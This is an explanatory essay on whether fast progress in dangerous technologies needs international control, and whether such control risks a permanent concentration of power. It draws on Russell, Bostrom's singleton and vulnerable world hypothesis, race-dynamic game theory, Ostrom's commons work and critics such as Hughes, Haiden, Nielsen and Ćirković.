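# Fast technological progress, international coordination and the concentration of power

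## The question, its terms and where it comes from

Some technologies could do more harm than any single government could contain. Nuclear weapons are the established example. Engineered pathogens, molecular nanotechnology (the proposed manufacture of objects atom by atom) and advanced artificial intelligence also recur in writing about the long-term future. Many who write about these technologies conclude that humanity can develop them quickly and survive only if states or developers act together to restrain them. Others answer that a body strong enough to hold the world to an agreement would also be strong enough to rule it, perhaps permanently. If both are right, humanity must choose between catastrophe and domination. The problem is about a century old and belongs as much to political philosophy and international relations as to the study of technology.

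### The argument

The dilemma rests on three premises:

1. Fast progress in dangerous technology needs international control if it is not to end in catastrophe.
2. Such control concentrates power: fewer people can decide matters for everyone, and the rest find them harder to resist or remove.
3. Power on a world scale may be impossible to undo.

The "may" in the last line is enough for the argument. Even a moderate chance of permanent domination is very bad, because every later generation would suffer under it. There is also reason to think a world regime would last longer than past tyrannies, since it would have no outside rivals to overtake it or take in its refugees. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, gave another reason in *Engines of Creation* (1986): rulers have so far needed their subjects' labour, and advanced machines would end that need while making mass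 killing easier.

Bertrand Russell had made most of the argument by 1924. *Icarus or The Future of Science* (Russell, 1924) replied to *Daedalus*, an essay in which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had promised great benefits from biology. Russell feared that science would instead serve "dominant groups". Telegraphs, railways and cheap newspapers had made it possible to run large organisations from a centre, but almost all of these were national, and their rivalry turned the gains of industry into preparation for war. He thought a scientific civilisation could not survive without a world government, but that such a government would come only by force, through the victory of one group, and would be "cruel and despotic" at first.

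Russell did not expect one group's domination of the world to be permanent. He thought that once the victors had put down the first half-dozen revolts, they would feel secure, work less hard and rule more mildly, until a fuller democracy than any in his day became possible. This is the weakest step in the essay, and Russell supplied an objection to it a few pages later, when he predicted that physiologists would learn to control emotions. A state could then give the children of its rulers a disposition to command and everyone else's children a disposition to obey. Rulers with that tool would have little reason to share power, however relaxed they became. In his last sentence, Russell wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable to world domination by one group after all.

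Others reject an earlier step in the argument. Some deny that fast progress needs international control, either because they think market-driven development slows before it does great harm or because they expect defences to keep pace with weapons. Some accept the need for control but deny that it must concentrate power, arguing that many parties can monitor and check one another without a central authority. Another reply is that power may concentrate faster without an agreement, because the winner of an unrestrained race would dominate everyone else. On this view, a global authority is still dangerous, but going without one is not necessarily safer.

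Relinquishment means giving up a line of research or a technology altogether because of its dangers. It is only a limited further way out, because a state that gives up a powerful weapon falls behind a rival that does not. Getting everyone to give it up would therefore take much the same control that the argument began with.

### Degrees of coordination

International coordination is any arrangement by which states or developers jointly restrain or direct a technology. Much depends on how strong the arrangement is. The weakest kind is a norm shared by scientists or governments, such as that nobody should build a certain weapon, with disapproval as the only sanction. A treaty turns the norm into a written promise, but each party may still have to judge for itself whether the others are keeping it, as under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectorate.

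An inspected treaty adds verification, which lets the parties check on one another. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can examine nuclear plants and report what they find, but they command no troops. Under a joint monopoly, the parties hand the technology to a common body, so that no state has its own programme to race with. The United States proposed something close to this for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. A world state would go beyond any one technology and hold general powers over its members, including the power to tax and coerce them.

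The largest jump in this series is from inspection to joint monopoly. States under an inspected treaty keep the means both to break the agreement and to punish a breach, whereas under a joint monopoly the common body holds at least one capability that no member can match.

International anarchy is the absence of any power above states that can enforce agreements between them. It does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy still trade, form alliances and keep many of their promises. Norms, treaties and inspections can all exist under it. The world these states live in is usually multipolar, meaning that it has several independent powers and none can overrule the rest.

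The contrasting term is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom took from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

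The definition of a singleton is wider than "world government", but narrower in one respect. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code could qualify. Bostrom imagined a moral code whose followers favour one another. If enough people adopt it and can tell who is complying, holdouts gain by joining, and the code may become universal. It is then a singleton, even without a government, provided that it guides behaviour closely enough to coordinate the whole world. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

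A dominant ruling group is one that can settle the main questions for a whole society and that the rest of the society cannot remove. A singleton has no such group if its inhabitants really do choose its goals by vote, and a dictatorship can have one in a single country while the world around it stays multipolar. The claim that international control concentrates power therefore contains two steps, which writers often treat as one even though someone can accept either and doubt the other. The first step is from coordination to a singleton, and the second is from a singleton to a ruling group that nobody can remove.

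### A race between two states

The usual argument for controlling fast progress, even when everyone can see the danger, is the race dynamic, in which each developer cuts safety or restraint because it fears that others will get ahead. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter on nanotechnology from the Foresight Institute, describes a scenario of this kind. In it, Japan leads in molecular manufacturing, Europe follows with growing hostility, and the United States joins late with huge resources. Military planners on all sides run war games and are shaken by the results.

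An example with two states shows how the pressure arises. Each can restrain its programme or race. Each cell lists state A's score first and state B's second, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is one point better for A in either case, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained.

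Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) applied it to two herders who share a meadow. If both limit their animals, they earn 10 each. If neither does, they earn nothing. If only one does, he loses 1 and his neighbour earns 11. Each herder again gains exactly one unit by not limiting his animals, whatever his neighbour does. A promise to cooperate does not change these payoffs unless something makes it binding.

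Now attach a penalty to racing. Let *p* be the chance of detection and *F* the loss that a detected racer suffers. On average, racing brings 4 − *pF* when the other side restrains, against 3 for restraint. When the other side races, it brings 1 − *pF*, against 0 for restraint. Both comparisons give the same condition:

*p* × *F* > 1

When the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 1, restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does. A penalty just above 2 is enough if inspectors catch half of all violations, but it has to exceed 10 if they catch one in ten.

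Inspectors can also make mistakes. If they wrongly punish a restrained state with probability *q*, restraint also carries an expected penalty of *qF*, and the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > 1. If they are as likely to punish a restrained state as a cheating one, no punishment is harsh enough to deter cheating. A larger prize also makes deterrence harder. If a lone racer would gain a lead worth 20 instead of 4, cheating on a restrained rival is worth 17 points more than restraint, and *p* × *F* must exceed 17. On this account, the technologies that most need an agreement also need the most severe enforcement.

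How well the example fits the world depends on the payoffs, which are open to dispute. If a race by both sides would almost certainly ruin both, at −10 each, a state whose rival is racing does better to hold back and take its 0, so racing is no longer the best reply to every move by its rival. The race dynamic is strongest where governments think the shared danger is real but uncertain and the loss from falling behind is immediate. Ostrom objected more generally that analysts hold the rules of the game fixed for convenience and then assume that real people cannot change them either. Unlike prisoners, who cannot rewrite the district attorney's terms, herders, fishers and governments can sometimes change the rules they face.

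### Who levies the penalty?

Someone has to impose the penalty, which raises the question of power. The simplest candidate is the other state. If the two states play the same round every year, B can answer any detected cheating by racing for one year. A then gets 1 point that year instead of 3, a loss of 2, so the threat deters A if B detects more than half of all violations. With two years of retaliation, A loses 4 points and the required detection rate falls to a quarter. This arrangement needs no third party, but B loses as much from the punishment as A does.

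The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the other parties will still be able to retaliate later. Bostrom argued that an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. When cheating could produce such a lead, an agreement needs early detection or an enforcer that the cheat cannot overtake.

One tradition concludes that the punisher must have power over the players. The political scientist William Ophuls, quoted in Ostrom's *Reflections on the Commons*, wrote that people could avoid environmental ruin only through "the tragic necessity of Leviathan". Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to make everyone keep the peace. A Leviathan for the whole world would be very close to a singleton.

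Ostrom replied that the players can sometimes write and enforce a contract themselves. Her example was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had come to blows over the best spots by the early 1970s. Through a decade of trial and error, they worked out a rota. Every September they draw lots for named fishing sites, and each day every boat moves one site along, so all get a turn at the good ones. A fisher who goes to a better site out of turn finds the fisher assigned to it already there. The fishers have dealt with the few violations in talks at the local coffeehouse.

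In the terms of the two-state example, the rota raises the chance of detection close to 1, so a very mild penalty is enough. This matters for the dilemma because it means good verification can replace a powerful enforcer, and the parties need only a weak central authority, or none, when cheating is hard to hide. But if a small hidden laboratory could break the agreement, cheating would rarely be detected and the penalty would have to be enormous. An enforcer able to impose that penalty on a great power would have to be a great power itself.

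The fishery is still very different from world politics. Its users could see one another at work. They enforced the rules themselves, but they had some backing from the state, since they deposited their list with the mayor and the local gendarme, and national law gave their cooperative its standing. Governments have no comparable authority above them. Verification also carries its own risk, because inspectors who can find a hidden laboratory anywhere can find many other things. Bostrom named improved surveillance among the technologies that could help a singleton to form and to last.

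A reward for restraint can have the same effect as a penalty. In the example, a reward worth more than one point has the same effect as a penalty of that size that is sure to be imposed. Drexler proposed a reward of this kind. He expected that some "leading force", probably under the control of one government or a group of them, would be the first to build assemblers, molecular machines able to make almost anything, including copies of themselves. It would then hand out limited assemblers, which could make houses or computers but not weapons, so that other groups would have less reason to develop their own. But the leading force would decide what the machines can make and who receives them. Drexler saw the danger and wrote that the world could not afford to let an oppressive state take the lead. He looked to institutions for a remedy, and compared constitutional checks and balances to the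 spare cables that keep a bridge standing when one snaps. The comparison holds only while the checks are independent of one another, and a single authority with a monopoly on the decisive technology would make that independence harder to maintain.

### Transhumanists and world order

Transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, face the dilemma directly because they want the fast progress that creates it. They have never agreed on the politics. *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), by the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, traces the disagreement through prominent British and American transhumanists from the 1920s to the present. Bell and Taillandier chose these figures for influence and variety, so the study describes positions but does not measure how many people held them.

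Haldane, whose *Daedalus* had provoked Russell, and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal were both socialists who wanted a world government run on scientific lines. Haldane called nationalism a "world-devouring conflagration", made deadly by modern weapons, and he welcomed the League of Nations as a sign that people wanted organisation on a planetary scale. Bernal looked to the Soviet Union and expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead humanity. He even imagined the Earth as a zoo, with unmodified humans managed so cleverly that they never notice their keepers.

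Haldane and Bernal saw power in the hands of scientists as part of the solution. Russell argued in *Icarus* that people who propose a reform imagine that people like themselves will administer it, when it passes instead to the average citizen. He thought a breeding programme, for example, would produce the types that the average official admires.

The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a liberal and an anti-communist. As the first Director-General of UNESCO, from 1946 to 1948, he hoped that education, science and mass media would create a single world culture as a basis for later political unity. He doubted that nation states would disappear. Bell and Taillandier stress how hierarchical his internationalism was. He did not challenge the British colonial system, and in 1938 he had signed a call for a world democratic federation under British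 leadership.

The Iranian-American futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, replaced institutions with machines as the means of unification. He thought decentralised computer networks would let everyone take part in every decision at once, making governments unnecessary. Yet he also wanted a centre sponsored by the United Nations to plan human reproduction, and he dismissed as "primitive" the idea that individuals should decide such things for themselves. He did not explain how a world without government would stop such a centre from governing.

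Max More, the British philosopher who founded the "extropian" movement in California around 1990, drew the opposite lesson and rejected the state altogether in favour of markets and private contracts. He later softened his position, and *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) records that he replaced the principle of "spontaneous order" with that of an "open society", which opposes authoritarian control and favours spreading power and responsibility widely.

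Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to open the movement to other political views. He argued that states should coordinate against risks to humanity's survival, because markets give little reward for preventing them, and that national sovereignty must give way when survival is at stake. He later proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make civilisational devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

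Bell and Taillandier find that nearly all of these rivals give a special role to an enlightened elite, whether of scientists, entrepreneurs or machines, and that most expect better human beings to achieve what better institutions have not. They include Bostrom's singleton, which they describe as rule by a benevolent and eventually non-human elite. Bostrom's 2005 definition is broader, since it allows a singleton whose inhabitants or their elected representatives decide what it does. But the definition doesn't explain how to bring about a singleton of that kind, and Russell, writing about the same transition eighty years earlier, expected the first such regime to be imposed by military force.

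## The case that fast progress needs global control

Russell wanted a world government because he feared war between industrial states. Bostrom later made a more general argument, covering anything people might invent, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, and Bostrom puts this down to luck. Humanity cannot put a ball back, because it has no way to un-invent anything.

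Bostrom's main example imagines that an atomic bomb could be made from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both difficult and expensive to produce. If the simple method had worked, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have asked his colleagues to stop publishing, but to convince them he would have had to tell them the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. After losing a few cities, states might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight with nuclear weapons until nobody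 can build any more of them.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from the example. In its exact form, it predicts that continued technological development will make devastation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
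2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The condition covers life inside states as well as anarchy between them. Even well-governed countries fail to prevent some murders, and that failure would matter far more if a murderer could destroy a city.

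Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. As a share of the population, the death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He includes events less severe than human extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. For example, people who value national sovereignty might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

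Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he predicts devastation only for a world that stays in the default condition, so civilisation would not necessarily be doomed.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

A technology could devastate civilisation in several ways, and Bostrom sorts them by who does the damage and why.

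| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals and small groups | A few people want destruction, and nobody can stop all of them |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states | Each gains by acting before its rival |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many ordinary people | Each gains a little from a slightly harmful act |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people | They overlook a hidden risk |

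The danger from easy nukes depends on how easy the weapon is to make and how destructive it is. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could make a weapon in a year. If it is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If it is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one such team has to succeed. Groups with such aims have existed, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

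If a first strike is safe for the attacker, it can lead to destruction that nobody wants. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because an attacker could not expect to find all of the other side's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have come through relatively unharmed, and fear alone could have driven either side to strike. He puts some technological races in the same class. The leading developer of machine superintelligence might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival who accepts greater risks.

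Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario requires no powerful actor. He supposes that the climate had been several times as sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Each driver or farmer would still have added only a tiny amount. He also imagines an act that saves people a small share of their yearly income but ruins civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people, given how little most people give to global charity, though he allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to help.

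The remaining type is an accident. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for a bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere. His clearest example of this type is a physics experiment that would turn ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroy the planet. The chance of this is negligible according to existing analysis, but that analysis could also contain a hidden flaw.

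A world authority would offer only limited protection against such accidents. Bostrom reserves this type for cases where the people in charge would go ahead even with perfect coordination, because they all misjudge the risk, and a world authority could misjudge it too. When many laboratories judge a risk independently, however, the least cautious one decides for everyone, and a world authority would prevent that.

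### Why partial remedies fall short

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, police them far more effectively, or establish effective global governance. Restricting technology looks the simplest. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for this approach, which he called relinquishment, in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots because their products, unlike guns, might copy themselves. He wanted nations to limit the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge" and to renounce the most dangerous work, as the peace movement had wanted them to renounce weapons of mass destruction.

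James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, accepts Joy's warning but rejects the ban he proposed. Hughes, a transhumanist who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, thinks governments would never enforce it, because the same technologies promise cures, new energy sources and cleaner industry. A ban would also block the research on smallpox, anthrax and Ebola needed to develop better vaccines and detectors, and states that kept the ban would be exposed to those that cheated. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Hughes adds that there are also natural catastrophes, such as pandemics and asteroid impacts, and that over several decades renouncing technology may be riskier than developing it.

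These objections are strong against giving up whole fields but much weaker against narrow bans. Bostrom agrees that a general halt is hopeless, and thinks a successful one would itself be a catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. But he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't justify making bombs easier to build. He calls the wider policy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences arrive first. This can give us more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances.

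Changing people's motives would help most where a few governments hold the dangerous weapon, since making two rivals friendlier is easier than reforming everyone on Earth. It would do little about easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. For a rough calculation, suppose the residual is one person in a million, or 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, so assume the number is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on. A residual of 8,000 can meet any requirement from 1 to 8,000, a range of about 3.9 factors of ten. Cutting it to 4,000 helps only if the requirement lies between 4,000 and 8,000, a range of 0.3 factors of ten. The risk therefore falls by 0.3 divided by 3.9, or about 8 per cent.

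Several familiar precautions also work only in some cases. Secrecy fails once someone else makes the same discovery. Governments cannot restrict materials as common as glass, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Hughes is also doubtful about self-regulation by scientists, companies or individual states. He welcomes codes of ethics and export controls because they gain time for stronger rules. But he thinks the main threats come from secret military programmes and groups hiding in closed states, and a professional code does little to restrain either.

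Bostrom concludes that only much stronger policing and much stronger global governance would work in general. Policing could stop an individual from building a bomb, but preventing a government from launching a first strike requires some power over governments. Some dangers require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without adequate policing would endanger everyone, so other countries would have grounds to make it comply, even if it had refused because its constitution protects privacy. The argument for stronger domestic policing therefore also supports creating an authority that can impose it on other countries.

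### The surveillance scheme

To show what very intensive policing could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in several directions. Software interprets the video and sound in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station. A "freedom officer" there can question the wearer through the tag, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only where there are enough other sensors, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use the system.

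Bostrom calculates that continuous surveillance of everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year. He offers no detailed estimate of what the system would cost to build. At that price, he expects it to save money by reducing crime and therefore spending on police, courts and prisons. False alarms could be a large expense, however. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in a thousand each day, officers would have to examine eight million false alarms a day. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would accept much worse mistakes, such as imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

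Bostrom has serious reservations about surveillance. It could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who knew that everything they said was on record might become timid and conventional. A government could build the system and leave it switched off until an emergency, but he concedes that even this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone could later switch it on to oppress people. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use the system, and showing each official only the information needed for the task. The consent requirement is hard to combine with the speed he demands, because any of these bodies could delay a response, and he warns that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to act.

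Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic. He thinks the protection might be worth it even if the project raised the risk of totalitarianism. But he gives no overall verdict on surveillance or global governance. He claims only to have found an additional reason for them, and he mostly leaves aside the reasons it has to be weighed against.

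### How strong must the authority be?

Hughes would give the job to international agencies with authority over particular technologies. They would inspect laboratories, check that governments were enforcing the rules, and could impose sanctions ranging from trade penalties to military force. One of his examples, from the geneticist George Church, is to register every machine that makes DNA, fit it with a locator, program it to refuse to make DNA for dangerous pathogens, and sell it only to approved laboratories. Another is to use satellites to look for the heat of runaway nanomachines.

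Inspectors can overlook the facilities needed for dangerous biology and nanotechnology, which are much smaller than those needed for a nuclear weapon. Hughes thought the idea of a facility was irrelevant to artificial intelligence, although developers now train the most capable systems in very large data centres. Where detection is unlikely, the agencies would need either severe penalties or very intrusive monitoring. Hughes accepts the monitoring and says it would have to be more invasive than nuclear inspection.

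Hughes relies on open societies to keep global control tolerable. He thinks freedom makes regulation more effective, because unions, campaign groups and independent scientists can report a dangerous laboratory in a democracy but not under a closed regime. That is a good point about democracies, but by his own account the worst threats lie in closed societies, where no such groups exist. He also wants popular pressure to keep the agencies from becoming weak or falling under the influence of those they regulate. He says much less about agencies that become too strong, though he would give them access to the world's laboratories and the backing of armies.

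Bostrom's requirements cover fewer matters but are less strict about who holds power. His world authority must be able to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate races to develop black-ball technologies. It need not make states cooperate on anything else. But he also writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower would do if it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The argument from vulnerability is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer a democratic world authority to an empire. Anyone who prefers a democratic authority needs a further argument for it and has to show that it could act in time.

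In an earlier note on singletons, Bostrom weighed their general advantages and disadvantages. He expected a good singleton to end arms races, which are costly even when they do not lead to war. He thought it could also prevent a race to colonise space that used up shared resources, and steer humanity away from harmful paths of evolution. He argued that an early singleton might even prevent domination, because without one, a single state or small elite could gain a decisive technological lead and take what it liked. That state or elite might then form a singleton anyway, on much less equal terms.

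Bostrom's main worry was that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation at once. It would have no rivals to overtake it, its people would have nowhere to emigrate, and no foreign power could intervene. It would also receive no inventions from abroad and have no better-run neighbours whose example could inspire reform or revolution. A good singleton might therefore allow a variety of societies within its borders, but a later government could withdraw that permission. He also listed extra bureaucracy as a drawback, along with the danger of war if one country tried to create a singleton by force. And since surveillance can help a singleton to last, a system that protects the world from a black ball could also help a world tyranny stay in power against its subjects' will.

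### Haiden's argument for a world state

Michael Haiden (2022), in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, argues that only a world state could regulate technology that raises healthy people's strength, intelligence or other capacities beyond the normal human range. He assumes that at least some of this technology needs regulation, and fears that competition between countries will prevent it. A government that wanted better soldiers or a more productive workforce might secretly permit what it had promised to ban. Even if ethicists in two hostile countries promised each other to sabotage their own armies' programmes, neither group could be sure that the other would succeed. If only one group succeeded, its country would be left defenceless.

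Haiden considers three ways to soften this competition:

- **International institutions** can make cooperation pay, because states that expect to meet again have reason to keep their promises. He thinks enhancement offers gains too large for this to work, and that the leading countries would stay out of any treaty. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer did win almost universal support, but substitutes for the chemicals already existed.
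- **Democratic peace**, the finding that democracies do not fight one another, might spread if every state became democratic. But democracies still compete economically, and voters could punish a government that let their industries fall behind.
- **Norms** can change what states regard as acceptable. Haiden doubts that they hold when power is at stake, and points out that American officers considered using nuclear weapons in the Korean War despite the growing taboo.

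He also thinks the threat of retaliation, which has helped prevent nuclear war, would not help here, because nobody treats a better-educated or genetically improved workforce as an act of war. Having ruled out the alternatives, he concludes that only a world state could regulate enhancement.

Haiden's process of elimination is incomplete because he tests each remedy separately. Governments can combine remedies, for example by backing a norm with inspections and with trade penalties for countries that stay outside. He also does not discuss an agreement among only the few leading countries, or a joint monopoly over a particular technology. If substitutes made his example, the Montreal Protocol, easy to agree on, governments could look for safer substitutes for other technologies and so reduce the gain from cheating. The Korean War is also weak evidence, because the officers considered nuclear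 weapons but the United States did not use them.

He also holds treaties to a higher standard than the world state. He argues that treaties would fail because some countries would cheat or stay out, but people inside a world state would cheat too. He cites the Tour de France, where so many leading cyclists have taken drugs that those who don't may be unable to compete. A world government would face the same struggle against cheats, though no rival governments would protect them.

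Haiden takes the risk of tyranny seriously but answers it only briefly. He concedes that people under an autocratic world state would have nowhere to flee, and that there would be no foreign power to fight it as the Allies fought Nazi Germany. He also concedes that a world state might break down in a global civil war. He answers that nobody should impose a world state by force. Instead, he thinks philosophers should help people build solidarity across borders from the bottom up, and might draft a constitution for a just world state.

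This could make the founding of a world state more legitimate, but Haiden does not explain what would remove a government that later broke the constitution. The answer also undermines his argument by elimination, because people with enough solidarity to merge their countries would probably have enough to keep a treaty on enhancement. Since Haiden thinks only the most extreme scenarios threaten human extinction, he has a weaker reason than Bostrom to accept the risk of tyranny.

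### Does the urn hold a black ball?

Nobody knows whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and no ordinary experiment could settle it. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the hypothesis concerns every technology anyone might ever invent. How dangerous each one is also depends on what else exists. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building regulations, and a virus is less dangerous to people who are already immune. Even a cheap device that killed everyone would not prove the hypothesis, because it would show that such devices are possible but not that civilisation was almost bound to find one.

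Nielsen describes an opposing view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its ruin nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay weak. He held this view for most of his life, and complains that many technologists treat it as obvious without arguing for it. It is no better proven than Bostrom's hypothesis, and many positions are possible between the two.

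Nielsen is cautious because nature has surprised well-informed people before. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there until the inhabitants understood enough chemistry. Then one of them could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start a blaze that spread across the sands, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the planet is an illustration of how a danger could stay hidden, not a worked-out prediction.

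Nielsen argues that a dangerous technology could be easy to make and still never have arisen by accident, because chance tries only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones. A long safe past is therefore weak evidence about the safety of deliberate invention. But we can't tell from his examples how common black balls are, because a list of surprises leaves out the disasters that people feared but that turned out to be impossible, such as Teller's idea that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

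In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes learning more about which technologies could be dangerous before building any new system of control. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as a random draw from an urn and then looks for ways to cope with the result. He wants researchers to start by drawing up a "tech tree", like those in strategy games, that shows which inventions depend on which others and marks the branches that lead to danger. The tree would not have to include every detail. A good mechanic can repair a car without knowing all of its thousands of parts, because he understands how the main groups of parts work together.

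Ćirković expects critics to say that the space of possible technologies is too large to map. He answers that experts have often called things impossible shortly before someone did them, and he puts the burden of proof on the critics. Orville Wright, for instance, said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. But this example also counts against mapping, since Wright knew as much about aeroplanes as anyone and still misjudged what they would do. The comparison with a mechanic has a similar weakness, because a mechanic works on a machine that someone has already designed and built. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, the mapmakers could not have marked fire as a danger until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone who read their work could have started a fire.

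A good map would therefore be dangerous itself. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb-making method so simple that he did not want to describe it. If mapmakers found something comparable, they would have to keep it secret, and whoever held the full map would have unusual power. Mapping cannot rule out an unexpected black ball, but it is still worthwhile where the danger is already partly visible, as with machines that make DNA, because it can direct controls to a few places and leave most research alone.

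### Precaution on both sides

Uncertainty alone does not defeat the case for control. Hughes argues that even a small chance of such a great catastrophe deserves serious attention. Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and governance roughly in proportion to its probability. But this control also carries a small chance of something terrible.

The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance of devastation without new controls, *r* the share of that risk that the controls would remove, and *D* the harm of devastation. Let *q* be the extra chance of lasting tyranny that the controls create, and *T* the harm of that tyranny. Ignoring ordinary costs and benefits, the controls are worth having if

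*p* × *r* × *D* > *q* × *T*

If *p* is 10 per cent, the controls halve the risk, and the two disasters are equally bad, then control is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. If lasting tyranny would be ten times as bad, the limit falls to 0.5 percentage points. No one has reliable figures for any of these quantities, but the limit depends heavily on the relative size of *D* and *T*.

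Bostrom sets his threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of humanity. Humanity could recover from such a loss, but not from a permanent tyranny. Setting the threshold this low makes the hypothesis more likely to be true but weakens it as a reason for a remedy that may be irreversible. The case for control is much stronger if the black ball would cause extinction. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis about such existential catastrophes but does not base his argument on it.

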